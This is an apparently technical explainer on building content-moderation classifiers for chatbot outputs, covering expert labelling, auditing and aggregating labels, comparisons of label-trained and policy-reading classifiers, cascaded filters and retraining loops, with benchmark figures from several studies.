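The researchers invented four simple codes: a dress code, a school meal policy, a rule about dogs in flats and guidelines for online comments. Each prohibited three features, such as high sugar content in a meal. One group of labellers saw only the features and marked which were present, and any "yes" counted as a violation. Another group read the rule and judged whether the item broke it, then marked the features that justified the verdict. Each code had 2,000 items, and twenty people from each group labelled each item.

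The factual questions produced more violations under all four codes. The average gap was under 8 percentage points for clothing and comments and between 15 and 20 points for meals and pets. Part of the gap could arise because one doubtful "yes" out of three is enough for a violation. But labellers who knew the rule were also less likely to mark 11 of the 12 individual features as present. Telling the first group what setting the item was meant for did not eliminate the gap. Balagopalan and colleagues suggest that people give the benefit of the doubt when a "yes" amounts to an accusation.

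Classifiers trained on the factual labels flagged too many items when the researchers tested them against direct judgements. Training on factual labels reduced accuracy by as much as corrupting 20% to 40% of the training labels or discarding 50% to 95% of the data.

The earlier paper by Röttger and colleagues uses similar words for a different distinction, which concerns whose standard labellers apply. Their "descriptive" labelling collects people's own beliefs, while their "prescriptive" labelling asks people to apply one standard from a guide. Balagopalan and colleagues focus on the question labellers are asked. They argue that even prescriptive labelling asks for a fact (is this hate speech?) rather than a judgement that somebody broke a rule. A company screening outputs should want labellers to apply its own standard, and should ask them whether the output breaks it.

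Results with language models are mixed. Lyu and colleagues used the same model, Llama 3.3 70B, in two ways. As a judge, it received the rules and decided whether each chatbot reply complied. As a fact extractor, it answered factual questions about the conversation, and a program then applied the rules. The judge marked 55 of the 65 replies that already contained a crisis resource as still needing one. The same model found the resource in 54 of those 55 when asked only whether one was present. But the judge raised fewer false alarms about whether the user was in crisis, at 28.4% against 48.1% for the fact-based version. The fact-based version treated every uncertain fact as the more dangerous possibility, which may explain some of its false alarms.

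A direct factual question works well for checking whether a reply includes a helpline number, because the answer is definite. Answers to factual questions can mislead when the labeller has to judge whether somebody is in crisis, since that depends on how much weight to give ambiguous remarks. For the advice clause, a program can check whether the output mentions a dose, but a labeller using the guide should decide whether it gives advice.

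### Auditing labellers when breaches are rare

How often a labeller agrees with an expert can be a misleading measure when violations are rare. If 0.1% of outputs break a rule, a batch of 100,000 contains 100 violations. A labeller who marks everything as permitted is right about the other 99,900, and so scores 99.9% without finding any violations.

Real violations can be rarer still. Markov and colleagues found self-harm in 0.04% of the user prompts they sampled and hateful threats in 0.017%. At 0.017%, a random audit of 1,000 prompts would usually contain no hateful threats, so the auditor would learn nothing about how labellers handle them.

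For each category, OpenAI's team therefore had an auditor check 10 random items that labellers had marked as violations and 10 that the current classifier gave a more than 50% probability of being violations. The first ten reveal items that labellers wrongly flagged, and the second ten reveal some violations they missed. The team then calculated an F1 score for the labels, treating the auditor's verdicts as correct.

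Suppose the auditor confirms nine of the ten items marked as threats. Of the ten high-scoring items, the auditor considers seven to be threats, and the labeller had marked four of those and none of the other three. The labeller has 13 correct flags, one wrong flag and three misses:

F1 = 2 × 13 / (2 × 13 + 1 + 3) ≈ 0.87

On the same high-scoring items, the labeller who permits everything would find none of the seven threats and score zero. Separate scores for each category also show where a labeller needs retraining, since someone who is excellent at labelling sexual content may be poor at labelling threats.

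Twenty items is still a very small sample. If the auditor confirms nine out of ten flags, the labeller's true precision could be anywhere from about 60% to 98%, so one bad audit is a reason to check more examples, not to dismiss the labeller. The sample also over-represents violations that the classifier can already recognize. A new kind of threat that both the labeller and the classifier miss will appear in neither group of ten.

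Kappa is also unstable when there are few violations. The two trainees agreed on 93 of 94 cases under the medication rule, for a kappa of 0.88, but only five cases were positive. If they had disagreed on one more of those five, kappa would have fallen to about 0.74.

Markov and colleagues had a second check for mistakes already in the training data. They periodically split the data in half, trained a model on each half and used it to score the other. They flagged items where the model's prediction contradicted the existing label, and auditors examined a random sample of these. If more than 30% of the sample was mislabelled, the team had every flagged item relabelled. This check finds isolated mistakes better than systematic ones, because a mistake that labellers make repeatedly appears in both halves and both models learn it.

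Comparing labellers with each other and with the golden set helps to catch consistent mistakes. At Pinterest, Tian and colleagues treat low agreement between labellers as a sign of ambiguous policy or poor training. If labellers agree with each other but not with the golden set, they have probably all misunderstood the rule in the same way, and Pinterest retrains everyone on it.

### Why labellers disagree

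Low agreement alone doesn't tell a team what to fix. Oesterling and colleagues, most of whom work at Apple, separate three causes:

- **Mistakes in doing the task.** A labeller misunderstands the instructions, for instance by judging the user's question along with the chatbot's answer. Better training and quality control should help.
- **Ambiguous policy.** A ban on offensive language doesn't settle whether a history lesson may quote it. Somebody has to clarify the text.
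- **Differing values.** Labellers understand the rule but hold different views about what is harmful. The company then has to decide whose view it will adopt, or how to accommodate several.

The last two can be hard to tell apart, because clarifying a vague rule often means choosing between people's values.

To find the cause, Oesterling and colleagues inferred each labeller's working rules from the labels alone. They call the result an Annotator Policy Model. They asked GPT-4o to list everything relevant to safety in BeaverTails, a public collection of prompts and answers. They then merged near-duplicates, so that "bullets" and "gunpowder" became "ammunition", which left 483 concepts. A program recorded which concepts appeared in each text, about ten on average. Finally, they fitted a small model that predicts one labeller's verdicts from those concepts.

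The researchers tried two kinds of model. One gives each concept a weight and flags a text when the total weight of the concepts present reaches a threshold. The other learns rules such as "flag if A and B are both present, or if C is". Both treat a text as safe by default, and the presence of a concept can only count against it. All labellers share the same list of concepts, so the researchers can compare two people by listing the rules that appear in only one person's model.

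The first tests used five language models as labellers, partly because the researchers could give them known instructions. On BeaverTails texts about drugs and weapons, any two of the five disagreed on 10% to 20% of the examples. The small models predicted a labeller's verdicts on new texts with 71% to 83% accuracy, and with 74% to 80% accuracy on a second collection. But on BeaverTails, the version with explicit rules caught only 47% to 78% of the texts that a labeller had called unsafe, depending on the labeller.

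In another test, the researchers told GPT-4o to treat weapons as safe in one run (Alice) and drugs as safe in another (Bob). As expected, the inferred rules unique to Alice all concerned drugs, and those unique to Bob all concerned weapons.

The researchers also checked whether the concepts influenced the verdicts or merely appeared alongside them. GPT-4o edited unsafe texts to remove the concepts that the small model relied on, and the original labeller judged the new version. In most cases, the labeller's verdict matched the small model's prediction. Some edits were poor tests because GPT-4o had added a disclaimer and left the dangerous content in place.

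The results from human raters were more useful. The DICES dataset contains 350 chatbot conversations, each rated by 123 people, and labels from safety experts. The raters were supposed to judge only the chatbot's response. Oesterling and colleagues built a model for each rater and compared it with one built from the experts' labels.

Some raters misunderstood the task and flagged conversations in which the user was offensive but the chatbot responded safely. Others objected when the chatbot changed the subject instead of refusing, or asked a friendly follow-up question about a harmful topic. The experts considered both acceptable, but the instructions were unclear about both, and it is reasonable to object to encouraging a dangerous conversation.

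The researchers also built models from the majority labels of demographic groups. In one conversation, a user insisted that the Earth is flat, and the chatbot responded warmly before asking whether the user had seen Mount Everest. Millennial raters tended to call this response unsafe, while older raters were more likely to accept it. Oesterling and colleagues don't claim that age caused the difference. With only 350 conversations, some differences between two sets of rules may also be due to chance in how the models were fitted. The researchers found cases where groups had different rules for texts they agreed on.

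The method shows what a labeller reacts to but not why, so someone still has to ask. A labeller who flags every change of subject, for example, may have misread the instructions or may believe that chatbots should confront falsehoods. Jafari and colleagues interviewed their psychiatrists and found three coherent approaches: one put safety first, another tried to keep the user engaged, and the third emphasized cultural context. More training on the rubric would probably not have reconciled them. Oesterling and colleagues have not yet tested whether rewriting a policy based on their models makes labellers more consistent.

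### Combining the labels

When labels conflict, a company can have somebody decide, take a vote or keep all the answers.

In adjudication, a senior expert or a meeting settles each dispute. This suits a golden set, which is small and has to represent what the company means by its rule. The expert can also explain the decision and add it to the guide. Reviewing only disputed cases, as Chakrabarti and colleagues did with their two wordings of a policy, saves time. The risk is that "the experts' label" becomes one person's opinion. In the study by Lyu and colleagues, the two trainees fully agreed on 41 of the 94 cases, and an agreed rule for deferring to one of them settled 52 others. When the researchers recalculated their results with the other trainee's labels, none of the conclusions reversed, although one figure moved by 9.8 percentage points. This check takes little work, and every team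 that adjudicates could run it.

Majority vote is better for large volumes, where most errors are slips. If three labellers are each right 90% of the time and their mistakes are independent, the majority is right 97% of the time. In practice, the gain is smaller because mistakes are rarely independent. People misread the same sentence in the same way, and a vote can't correct an error that most labellers share. At Pinterest, Tian and colleagues found that three non-expert reviewers voting together were 3.6 percentage points more accurate on adult content than one alone. Voting also hides minority views. In the DICES data, most demographic groups considered some conversations unsafe that the overall majority considered safe.

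The third option is to record how the labellers split, for example that 12 of 20 saw a violation. Averaging the psychiatrists' scores would hide their disagreement. If one gives an answer 1 out of 5 and another gives it 5, the average of 3 represents neither opinion. A classifier can learn to predict the split, and the company can decide how many objections are enough to flag an output. It might flag an output when a fifth of labellers see encouragement of suicide, but require a clear majority for profanity.

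Recording how much people disagree requires more labellers per item. *Building better AI benchmarks* (Korn and Welty, 2026) presents a method for balancing the number of items against the number of raters for each one. For example, 3,000 labels could cover 1,000 outputs with three labellers each or 100 outputs with 30. The first option includes more kinds of output, while the second shows much more clearly how people divide over each one. The extra detail doesn't always change a decision. When Hakimi and colleagues repeated their comparison of classifiers using labels that reflected the crowd's disagreement, human and GPT-5.2 labels each gave better results with the same underlying models as before.

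The main objection to keeping the spread of labels is that a written policy is supposed to have one meaning. Röttger and colleagues argue that when labellers are applying a guide, disagreement shows that someone misapplied it or that the guide is inadequate, and the team should find out which. If a company only records that its labellers split 12 to 8 on doses of blood pressure tablets, the user and the classifier still have no rule to follow.

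For policy screening, that favours adjudicating the golden set and using votes for most of the training data. The individual labels are still worth storing, because if a policy specialist later decides the eight dissenters read the clause correctly, the team can find the other outputs on which the same people were outvoted.

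## Choosing between a classifier trained on labels and one that reads the policy

A team with a labelling guide and several thousand expert labels can train a model on the labels, so that it learns what the forbidden outputs have in common, or give the guide to a language model and have it classify each output. A classifier trained on labels is usually cheaper to run, while one that reads the policy is easier to change. Both need expert labels, at least to measure how often they are wrong.

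### From text to a score for each category

The model behind OpenAI's 2022 moderation service is a good example of the older design. Markov and colleagues started with a small GPT model that had already learned a lot about language by predicting text. Such a model turns a passage into a long list of numbers, which it normally uses to predict the next word. The team replaced the part that predicts words with eight small networks, called heads, each of which produces one score from the same numbers.

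Five heads covered sexual content, hate, violence, self-harm and harassment. The other three covered sexual content involving minors, hateful threats and extremely graphic violence. A death threat against an ethnic group could therefore score high for hate, hateful threats and violence at once. Markov and colleagues found that separate heads interfered with each other less than the eight outputs of a single larger network did.

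In training, the model scores an example, and the training program compares the score with the label and adjusts the model slightly to reduce the error, without using the policy text. If p is the score, a common measure of error is −log(p) for a violation and −log(1 − p) for a permitted text. A threat that scores 0.2 produces an error of 1.61, while one that scores 0.9 produces an error of 0.11.

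A classifier trained on labels can learn a rule that nobody wrote. Earlier versions of OpenAI's model sometimes treated the bare phrase "all immigrants." as hateful, possibly because 17 of the 21 training examples that contained it were hateful.

The design is still in use. In November 2026, the AI company Reflection released a classifier that gives 14 scores to a user's request or to the model's response. Ovalle, Proud and colleagues (2026), in *Iris Content Guard*, describe how they handled overlapping categories. Fraud is also an illegal activity, so an example labelled only as fraud should not be used to train the classifier to answer "no" for illegal activity. For each harmful example, they therefore counted at most one unrelated category as a "no" and ignored the other unmarked categories.

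### What happens when the policy changes

Suppose a company changes its policy to allow outputs that interpret a person's symptoms, as long as they don't recommend anything. A classifier trained on labels will keep flagging these outputs, because they count as violations in its training data. The company has to find the affected examples, relabel them and retrain the classifier. If its labels recorded the level of advice in each output, it can work out the new labels from the old ones, but it still has to retrain.

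Labels made under one organization's definitions also transfer imperfectly to another's. On test texts labelled under OpenAI's categories, the 2022 model detected hate better than Google's Perspective API, with an AUPRC of 0.80 against 0.69. On comments labelled by Jigsaw, the Google unit behind Perspective, it detected threats less well than Perspective, with 0.61 against 0.75, though the two organizations' definitions of a threat matched only approximately.

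In *Case as Judge*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of a policy change at Xiaohongshu, a Chinese social media company. Expert moderators labelled 50,000 public posts for hostility between men and women, on four levels from safe to high risk. A revised policy with new exemptions then changed the labels of 10,000 posts.

A language model fine-tuned on the labels had average precision and recall of about 77% under the original policy and 65% under the revised one. This is roughly what to expect from a classifier that still applies the old rules. It would get about 77% of the four-fifths of posts whose labels didn't change right, which is 62% of the total, plus a few of the changed posts by luck. The same model without fine-tuning, given the policy in its prompt, fell only from 50% to 46%. It was easier to update but much less accurate under both policies.

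The researchers' own system keeps the labels outside the model. It reduces each post to a structured summary that preserves the most informative phrases, then finds the 16 most similar posts in a library of 40,000 labelled cases. Each case that is similar enough counts as a vote for its label, and if none are similar enough, a person reviews the post. When the policy changes, the team edits the labels in the library without changing the models. Average precision and recall stayed above 82%.

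This avoids retraining but not relabelling. If the changed labels were spread evenly, about 8,000 of the 40,000 cases needed a new label. A fine-tuned model retrained on the same new labels would presumably have recovered much of the lost performance.

### Giving the model the policy

A policy-reading classifier processes the policy and the output together, so changing a sentence of the policy can change the verdict without retraining. Some return only the verdict, while others, including gpt-oss-safeguard, write out their reasoning first, and developers can choose how much reasoning the model does.

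A classifier that reads the policy can enforce a rule for which nobody has collected examples. A gaming forum could write a policy on posts about cheating and start using it the same day. OpenAI recommends gpt-oss-safeguard for new or changing harms, for subjects too subtle for small classifiers, and for developers with few labelled examples, if speed is not the main concern.

OpenAI still used expert labels to train Safety Reasoner, its internal model that reads the policy. It rewarded the model when its verdicts on texts matched those of human experts, aiming to teach it how a policy leads to a verdict so that it could apply new policies. OpenAI often launches a new model with a strict policy, then adjusts the policy as it learns more about the risks. Changing Safety Reasoner's policy takes less time than retraining a classifier.

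But Neumann and Turk (2026), in *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT*, warn that rules in a prompt cannot fully control a model's behaviour. A language model has already learned a lot about what is considered offensive, so if a policy is fairly conventional, the model can get most verdicts right while making little use of the policy's text.

### Contradictory Example Training

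Chakrabarti and colleagues designed CoPE's training to make that shortcut useless. They began with a moderately strict policy for each kind of harm and wrote four variations, from very permissive to very strict. For some kinds of harm, they made three to five small changes to each version, such as removing one group from the list of protected groups. This produced roughly 15 to 25 policies from one original. They labelled the same texts under every policy.

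A snide generalization about an ethnic group might break a hate speech policy that covers microaggressions but pass under one that covers only threats of violence. The training data includes the same sentence once with each policy, with opposite labels. A model that relies only on having memorized the sentence or on how offensive it is will get one of the two wrong, so it has to use the policy to get both right.

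This works only if each policy has a clear answer, so the team put a lot of effort into the Binocular Labeling method. If the policies were vague, general ideas about offensiveness would again predict the labels well.

The finished model, CoPE, has 9 billion parameters and outputs a single token, 0 or 1. Chakrabarti and colleagues tested it on hate speech, sexual content, self-harm, harassment, toxicity, violent threats and drug sales, using texts and policy versions held out of training. They report that it equalled or beat much larger models across the seven areas. Its F1 score was 91% on hate speech, compared with 87% for GPT-4o, and 90% on toxicity, compared with 75%. The two models tied at 88% on self-harm. CoPE's weakest area was harassment, at 73%, but GPT-4o scored 30% there because it missed 83% of the violations.

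These tests favour CoPE in two ways. The held-out policies were variations on the same originals as the training policies, and the labels came from the same process, in which a tool built on GPT-4 did most of the labelling. Ethos, a public collection of hate speech examples, is a fairer test because other people wrote its guidelines and labelled it. CoPE and GPT-4o tied at 84% on Ethos. That is still a good result for a model of CoPE's size, though GPT-4o dates from 2024 and is no longer a demanding comparison.

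### OpenAI's results for gpt-oss-safeguard

OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports three tests. In the first, each model received several policies at once and labelled each text under all of them. The other two used public datasets, one that OpenAI released with its 2022 moderation research and ToxicChat, which contains people's messages to a chatbot.

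| Model | Right under every policy | F1, OpenAI's 2022 set | F1, ToxicChat |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Safety Reasoner (internal) | 52.2% | 82.8% | 81.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3% | 82.9% | 79.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6% | 82.9% | 79.9% |
| gpt-5-thinking | 43.2% | 79.8% | 81.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 32.5% | 80.4% | 76.7% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 32.1% | 78.7% | 75.9% |

The figures in the first column are low partly because one wrong label makes the whole item count as wrong. If a model were right 92.6% of the time on each of ten policies, and its mistakes were independent, it would get all ten right on 0.926¹⁰ ≈ 46% of items. With five policies, 86% accuracy on each would give about the same result. OpenAI doesn't give the number of policies, and mistakes are rarely independent, so nobody can work out the accuracy on a single policy from the 46.3% figure. The test also puts several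 policies into one prompt, which OpenAI advises against.

The comparison between models is more useful. Training on policy labelling raised the larger model's score by about 14 percentage points over the gpt-oss model it came from, and brought both sizes slightly above gpt-5-thinking. The differences are much smaller on the public sets. The 120b version did no better than the 20b version on either set, so a team should try the smaller one first.

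OpenAI has found that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of high-quality labels can still outperform its gpt-oss-safeguard model, though it gives no figures. It suggests that training such a classifier may be worthwhile for more complex risks.

### The comparison in 2026

Reflection has since published some results. Ovalle and colleagues compared Iris with seven other models and gave their own 14-category policy to every one that could accept it. The table includes Shieldstral, a small policy-reading classifier from the French company Mistral, and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, a general-purpose model. The middle column gives the share of harmful responses that each model catches when it is allowed to flag at most 5% of safe ones.

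| Model | F1, responses | Caught at the 5% limit | Computation per item |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Iris Content Guard | 89.0% | 93.2% | 1.0× |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 80.3% | 31.0% | 5.3× |
| Shieldstral | 71.0% | 65.7% | 2.0× |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 67.9% | 35.4% | 3.0× |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 64.7% | 31.0% | 3.2× |

On users' requests, the F1 scores were closer, at 88.5% for DeepSeek and 88.8% for Iris. But at the 5% limit, DeepSeek caught only 46.6% of harmful requests, while Iris caught 78.6%. A model that reasons before giving a verdict tends to produce scores near 0 or 1. If it flags more than reviewers can handle, raising the threshold discards many true violations along with the false ones.

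Iris had a considerable advantage in this test because it had learned from labels made under Reflection's policy, which the test applied. The labels for the test responses came from a panel of three language models, not from experts. The choice of policy also matters on OpenAI's 2022 collection. There, gpt-oss-safeguard-120b scored 82.9% with OpenAI's own policies in the prompt. When the model was given Reflection's policy instead, Ovalle and colleagues measured 61.9% against the original labels, probably largely because those labels follow OpenAI's rules. Iris scored 79.8%.

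Iris's training also relied heavily on models that read the policy. Reflection had a group of language models apply the written policy to about 60,000 of Iris's training examples. A larger classifier, trained on an earlier batch of the labelled examples, supplied scores for another 107,000. The group's verdicts matched the majority of three human labellers on 88% of requests and 83% of responses. A company that changes its policy could have the group relabel the examples and then retrain the classifier. This would avoid most of the human labelling, but the classifier would still learn the group's mistakes.

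An independent comparison gives less reason to prefer one design over the other. *BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026) tested 33 systems from 17 developers. The best models built for content moderation and the best general-purpose models both detected between 93% and 96% of harmful material, and the typical specialized model was about five times faster. But the specialized group included both classifiers trained on labels and models that read the policy, and the test left out borderline content, where the wording of a policy matters most.

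*Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (Majumdar, Paul and colleagues, 2026) used harder material, real posts with text and images from the social network Bluesky. The researchers judged 2.7% of a random sample of 1,000 posts to be harmful. Gemini 3.5 had an F1 score of 0.60 when given Bluesky's complete policy, compared with 0.22 for Bluesky's own system. Adding detailed rules and exceptions to short category descriptions roughly halved the share of posts that models flagged and raised F1 scores by up to 25%.

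Models built for safety screening did worse than general ones. Llama Guard 4, which Meta trained on a fixed list of harms, scored 0.14 with its own list and 0.24 with Bluesky's policy in the prompt. The ordinary Llama 4 model scored 0.44 with Bluesky's policy. Training on a fixed set of categories apparently made the model worse at following a different set. Shieldstral is meant to accept any policy, but it flagged 34% of the random posts and scored 0.13, compared with 0.35 for the general Mistral model.

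These scores are based on only about 27 harmful posts, and the researchers did the labelling themselves, without expert moderators. Social media posts also differ from chatbot outputs. Still, a team that plans to give its own policy to a ready-made safety classifier should also test an ordinary language model.

In the same experiment, when examples of past decisions replaced the detailed policy, Gemini 3.5 did about as well, scoring 0.59 with ten typical posts for each category and 0.60 with the full text. However, processing the examples with every new post made labelling 2.7 times as expensive with Gemini and 32 times as expensive with GPT-5.6.

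### Testing a changed policy on unchanged content

An ordinary test set can't show whether a classifier follows the policy or merely recognizes things that policies usually forbid. To find out, a team has to keep the content the same, change the policy so that the right answer changes, and see whether the classifier's verdict changes too.

In *PolicyShiftGuard*, Song, Xu and colleagues (2026) built such a test for images. It pairs 265 images with an average of 7.55 policies each, making 2,000 cases. A medical education service might permit a picture of exposed skin that a family service would block. Three models recorded what each image contained, and fixed rules then determined the correct verdict under each policy.

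The Policy Shift Score is based on pairs of cases with the same image and type of risk but opposite correct answers. A classifier gets credit for a pair only if it gets both cases right. Suppose two policies permit an image and two forbid it, which makes four pairs. A classifier that is right under three of the four policies has an accuracy of 75%, but it gets both cases right in only two pairs, so it scores 50% for that image. The Policy Shift Score is the average of these image scores.

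A classifier that flags everything scores zero, yet if half the cases are violations, its F1 is a respectable-looking 67%.

| Model | Average F1 | Policy Shift Score | Time per image |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GuardReasoner-VL-3B | 59.2% | 3.2% | 2.1 s |
| GPT-5.4 | 57.8% | 45.5% | 1.0 s |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 70.6% | 50.6% | 6.0 s |
| PolicyShiftGuard-7B | 76.9% | 72.1% | 0.16 s |

GuardReasoner, a classifier built for safety screening, has a slightly higher F1 than GPT-5.4 but almost never changes its answer correctly when the policy changes, so F1 alone is a poor basis for choosing between them.

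PolicyShiftGuard, the researchers' own model, learned from pairs much like CoPE's. For each pair, training compares the violation score s under the policy that forbids the image with the score under the one that permits it:

penalty = max(0, m − [s(forbids) − s(permits)])

The penalty is zero once the first score exceeds the second by a margin m. Without the penalty, the 7B model's average F1 was 59.2% instead of 76.9%, so most of the benefit came from comparing the two cases directly. Half of the test used policies absent from training, and F1 was 67.0% on that half, compared with 86.8% on the familiar policies.

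In *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail*, Piao, Yan and colleagues (2026) judged the same images under five policies, including unconventional ones that treated every image as safe or banned even a kiss. They found that classifiers trained on one policy did much worse on unfamiliar ones.

Both of these tests use images, but a team can easily build a small version for text. For the advice clause, the team could take 50 outputs that recommend changing a dose and pair each with two policies, the usual one and one for a hospital tool that lets clinicians see such recommendations. If the classifier flags 48 outputs under the usual policy and 40 under the hospital policy, it is right under both policies for at most ten outputs, even if its F1 on the usual policy is high. The experts only need to check that the two policies give clear and opposite answers.

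### Speed, stability and reasons

Policy-reading classifiers use more computation because they process the policy as well as the output, and many write a long passage before they answer. In Reflection's tests, gpt-oss-safeguard-20b wrote an average of 1,758 tokens per item at its highest reasoning setting and 146 at its lowest. The low setting halved the computation, but the share of harmful requests caught at the 5% limit fell from 66.1% to 40.6%. The two runs used different versions of the serving software, which may account for part of the drop. At OpenAI, reasoning about safety has taken up as much as 16% of all computation in some launches.

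A classifier can read the policy and still be fast. CoPE takes less than a fifth of a second on a data-centre chip because it writes only one token. Written reasoning does not always help. In the experiments by Song and colleagues, it raised the Policy Shift Score of a 4-billion-parameter model that had not been trained for the task from 4.4% to 17.8%, but increased the time per image from 0.09 to 20 seconds. Among models trained for the task, the versions that answered immediately did better. *LPG* (2026) proposes a compromise for text, in which the model reasons in a few internal steps instead of writing its reasoning out.

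A label-trained classifier normally gives the same output the same score every time, while language models that write text can vary between runs. When Lu and colleagues had GPT-6.1-sol summarize the same posts five times, the five most similar cases in their library changed for 8% to 12% of posts, although overall precision and recall barely changed. Majumdar and colleagues also found that 4% to 5% of a model's verdicts changed when they included more or less of the policy in the prompt.

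Retraining a label-trained classifier can also change its verdicts on individual texts. Chakrabarti and colleagues cite research showing that even a different random starting point can have this effect. After each update to either kind of classifier, a team should run it on the same fixed set of outputs and review the verdicts that changed, even if the average score is the same.

The written reasoning is supposed to make up for some of the extra cost, because a reviewer can see which clause the model applied and use that to find problems. When Majumdar and colleagues asked two models to quote the rules behind their verdicts, the models relied on similar rules where they agreed and on noticeably different ones where they disagreed. In disputes over whether a post was rude, for example, one model tended to cite the definition of rudeness and the other the exceptions.

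The reason a policy-reading classifier gives may have little to do with its verdict. OpenAI warns that gpt-oss-safeguard's reasoning can contain hallucinated content, including language that doesn't reflect the policy it was given. An appeals team that copied this reasoning into a notice could cite a rule that doesn't exist. At a minimum, a screening program should check that any quoted clause appears in the policy. A better test is to delete the clause from the policy and run the classifier again. If the verdict stays the same and no other clause covers the output, the stated reason was probably not the real one.

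A label-trained classifier outputs only a score and a category, so auditors have to judge it by its results on labelled examples. The case library at Xiaohongshu is easier to inspect because reviewers can see the cases whose labels determined the verdict. They can correct a label they disagree with, though the similarity measure used to select the cases is still hard to explain.

### A cheap filter followed by a slower judge

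Companies can avoid much of the cost of a policy-reading classifier by running it only on content that a cheap filter has flagged, as OpenAI does for biology and self-harm content.

Suppose a service produces a million outputs, of which 1,000 break a rule. A fast filter catches 98% of the violations and wrongly passes on 5% of the permitted outputs, so 980 violations and 49,950 permitted outputs reach the slower judge. If the judge recognizes 90% of violations, it catches 882. Run on everything, it would have caught 900. If each judgement costs 20 times as much as a pass through the filter, the combination costs about a tenth as much as using the judge alone:

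(1,000,000 × 1 + 50,930 × 20) / (1,000,000 × 20) ≈ 0.10

The company misses 18 violations in exchange for that saving. The judge can't catch violations the filter misses, so the filter's threshold has to be low, even though most of what it passes on will be harmless. People who disguise what they are doing will get more violations past both stages than these figures show.

The filter can be very small. *GLiGuard* (2026) describes a classifier that is 23 to 90 times smaller than the models it was compared with and comes within 1.7 points of the best F1 score on prompts. It would still need testing at a low threshold, because a good F1 score doesn't guarantee that a filter misses very little.

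This arrangement also makes policy changes easier if the filter only detects the subject of an output and the judge decides whether it breaks the policy. For the advice clause, the filter could send the judge anything that discusses a person's health or legal position. If the company decided to permit interpretations of symptoms, it would only have to edit the judge's policy. But if it extended the clause to structural engineering, the filter would also need new labelled examples, because it would otherwise let advice about load-bearing walls through without sending it to the judge.

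The team can look for such gaps by running the judge on a random sample of the outputs that the filter let through. Experts then check the outputs the judge flags and some of those it passes, since the judge may miss the same violations as the filter.

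## Retraining the classifier on new expert labels

Every output an expert checks gives the company a label that it can use to train the next version of the classifier. Retraining never really ends, because users move on to new subjects, people find new ways to disguise what they want, and the chatbot that writes the outputs changes too. One round goes like this:

1. Take a large random sample of recent traffic, mask personal details and score the sample with the current classifier.
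2. Choose a few thousand items for experts to read.
3. Label them under the current guide.
4. Check the new labels, and look for mistakes in the old ones.
5. Retrain on the old and new labels together.
6. Test the new version on a fixed set of labelled outputs that never enters the training data.
7. Release the new version if it does better, and use its scores to start the next round.

OpenAI's 2022 work is still one of the fullest public accounts of this loop. The classifier is long out of date, but Markov and colleagues measured what different kinds of training data contributed, and companies seldom publish such measurements.

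### Choosing what the experts read

OpenAI's team chose items from the scored sample in three ways. It picked some at random from the whole sample and others at random from the items that scored above a threshold in some category, and so were likely violations. The rest were the items that scored closest to 0.5, where the classifier was least sure. The team then evened out the mixture by sampling each group of similar origin in proportion to the square root of its size. If one source supplied 10,000 items and another 100, the team would sample ten times as many items from the first as from the second, instead of a hundred times as many.

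Retraining only on flagged outputs, which are convenient to review because they are already in a queue, can make the classifier miss more violations. Suppose 1,000 of 100,000 outputs break the self-harm rule, and the classifier flags 1,200 outputs, 700 of them correctly. Reviewers see the 500 wrong flags but none of the 300 misses, so every correction they make teaches the classifier to flag less. After retraining, it flags 800 outputs, 640 of them correctly. Precision rises from 58% to 80%, but misses rise from 300 to 360. Reviewers also won't see outputs that use a new euphemism for self-harm if the classifier scores them at 0.02, too low to be flagged.

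A random sample of 2,000 outputs from the original traffic would contain about six of the 300 misses. Those six would reveal the problem and give the classifier its first examples of it. Once the classifier has learned from them, similar outputs score higher and begin to reach experts through the other two selections.

Dropping the high-scoring items would leave experts with very few violations to label in the rare categories. It would also leave confident false alarms uncorrected, such as the high hate score for the bare phrase "all immigrants." Without the items scored near 0.5, experts would spend much of their time confirming what the classifier already gets right, and the boundary between permitted and forbidden outputs would improve slowly. Markov and colleagues compared random sampling only with the full mixture, so how much each selection contributed is unknown.

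A second detector can also help select outputs for experts to label. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes one that Anthropic uses. After each response, Anthropic's model Claude is instructed to assess the conversation, and it returns the kind of harm, if any, and a priority for human review. At a false positive rate of 1%, this catches 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flags as potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones. These figures measure agreement with another classifier, not with experts. More relevant to retraining, self-assessment has since June revealed large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods missed, and has helped the company improve its other classifiers.

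### What 2,000 chosen labels contain

To test the mixture, Markov and colleagues first trained a classifier on 6,000 labelled examples from public sources. In each of three rounds, they scored 500,000 items from OpenAI's real traffic, chose about 2,000, had them labelled, added them to the training data and retrained the classifier. They ran the procedure twice, once with their selection method and once with random sampling. Both runs used the same test set of about 5,500 items from real traffic.

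About 40% of the chosen items broke at least one rule, compared with 3.4% of the random ones. The table converts the published percentages into the number of violations to expect among 2,000 labels.

| Category | Random sampling | Chosen items |
|---|---:|---:|
| Sexual content | 30 | 511 |
| Violence | 10 | 198 |
| Harassment | 11 | 128 |
| Hate | 3 | 62 |
| Self-harm | 2 | 37 |
| Hateful threats | fewer than 1 | 13 |

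Labelling 2,000 chosen items yields 37 examples of self-harm (1.85%), while labelling 2,000 random items yields about 2 (0.09%). Finding 37 by random sampling would take about 41,000 labels. After three rounds, the classifier trained on chosen items had improved more than the one trained on random items in every category, and by up to a factor of ten in the rare ones.

A classifier trained on the enriched sample, in which 40% of items break a rule, may give ordinary traffic scores that are too high, because violations are far less common there. The team therefore has to recheck its thresholds on a random sample after each retraining.

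### Why labels from real traffic helped most

In a separate experiment, Markov and colleagues started with about 90,000 public examples, then added 69,000 synthetic ones and finally 60,000 labelled items from OpenAI's traffic. The table shows the AUPRC on real traffic after each addition.

| Training data | Self-harm | Hate | Extremely graphic violence |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Public examples | 0.063 | 0.417 | 0.165 |
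| Synthetic examples added | 0.086 | 0.551 | 0.093 |
| Labelled production data added | 0.621 | 0.843 | 0.443 |

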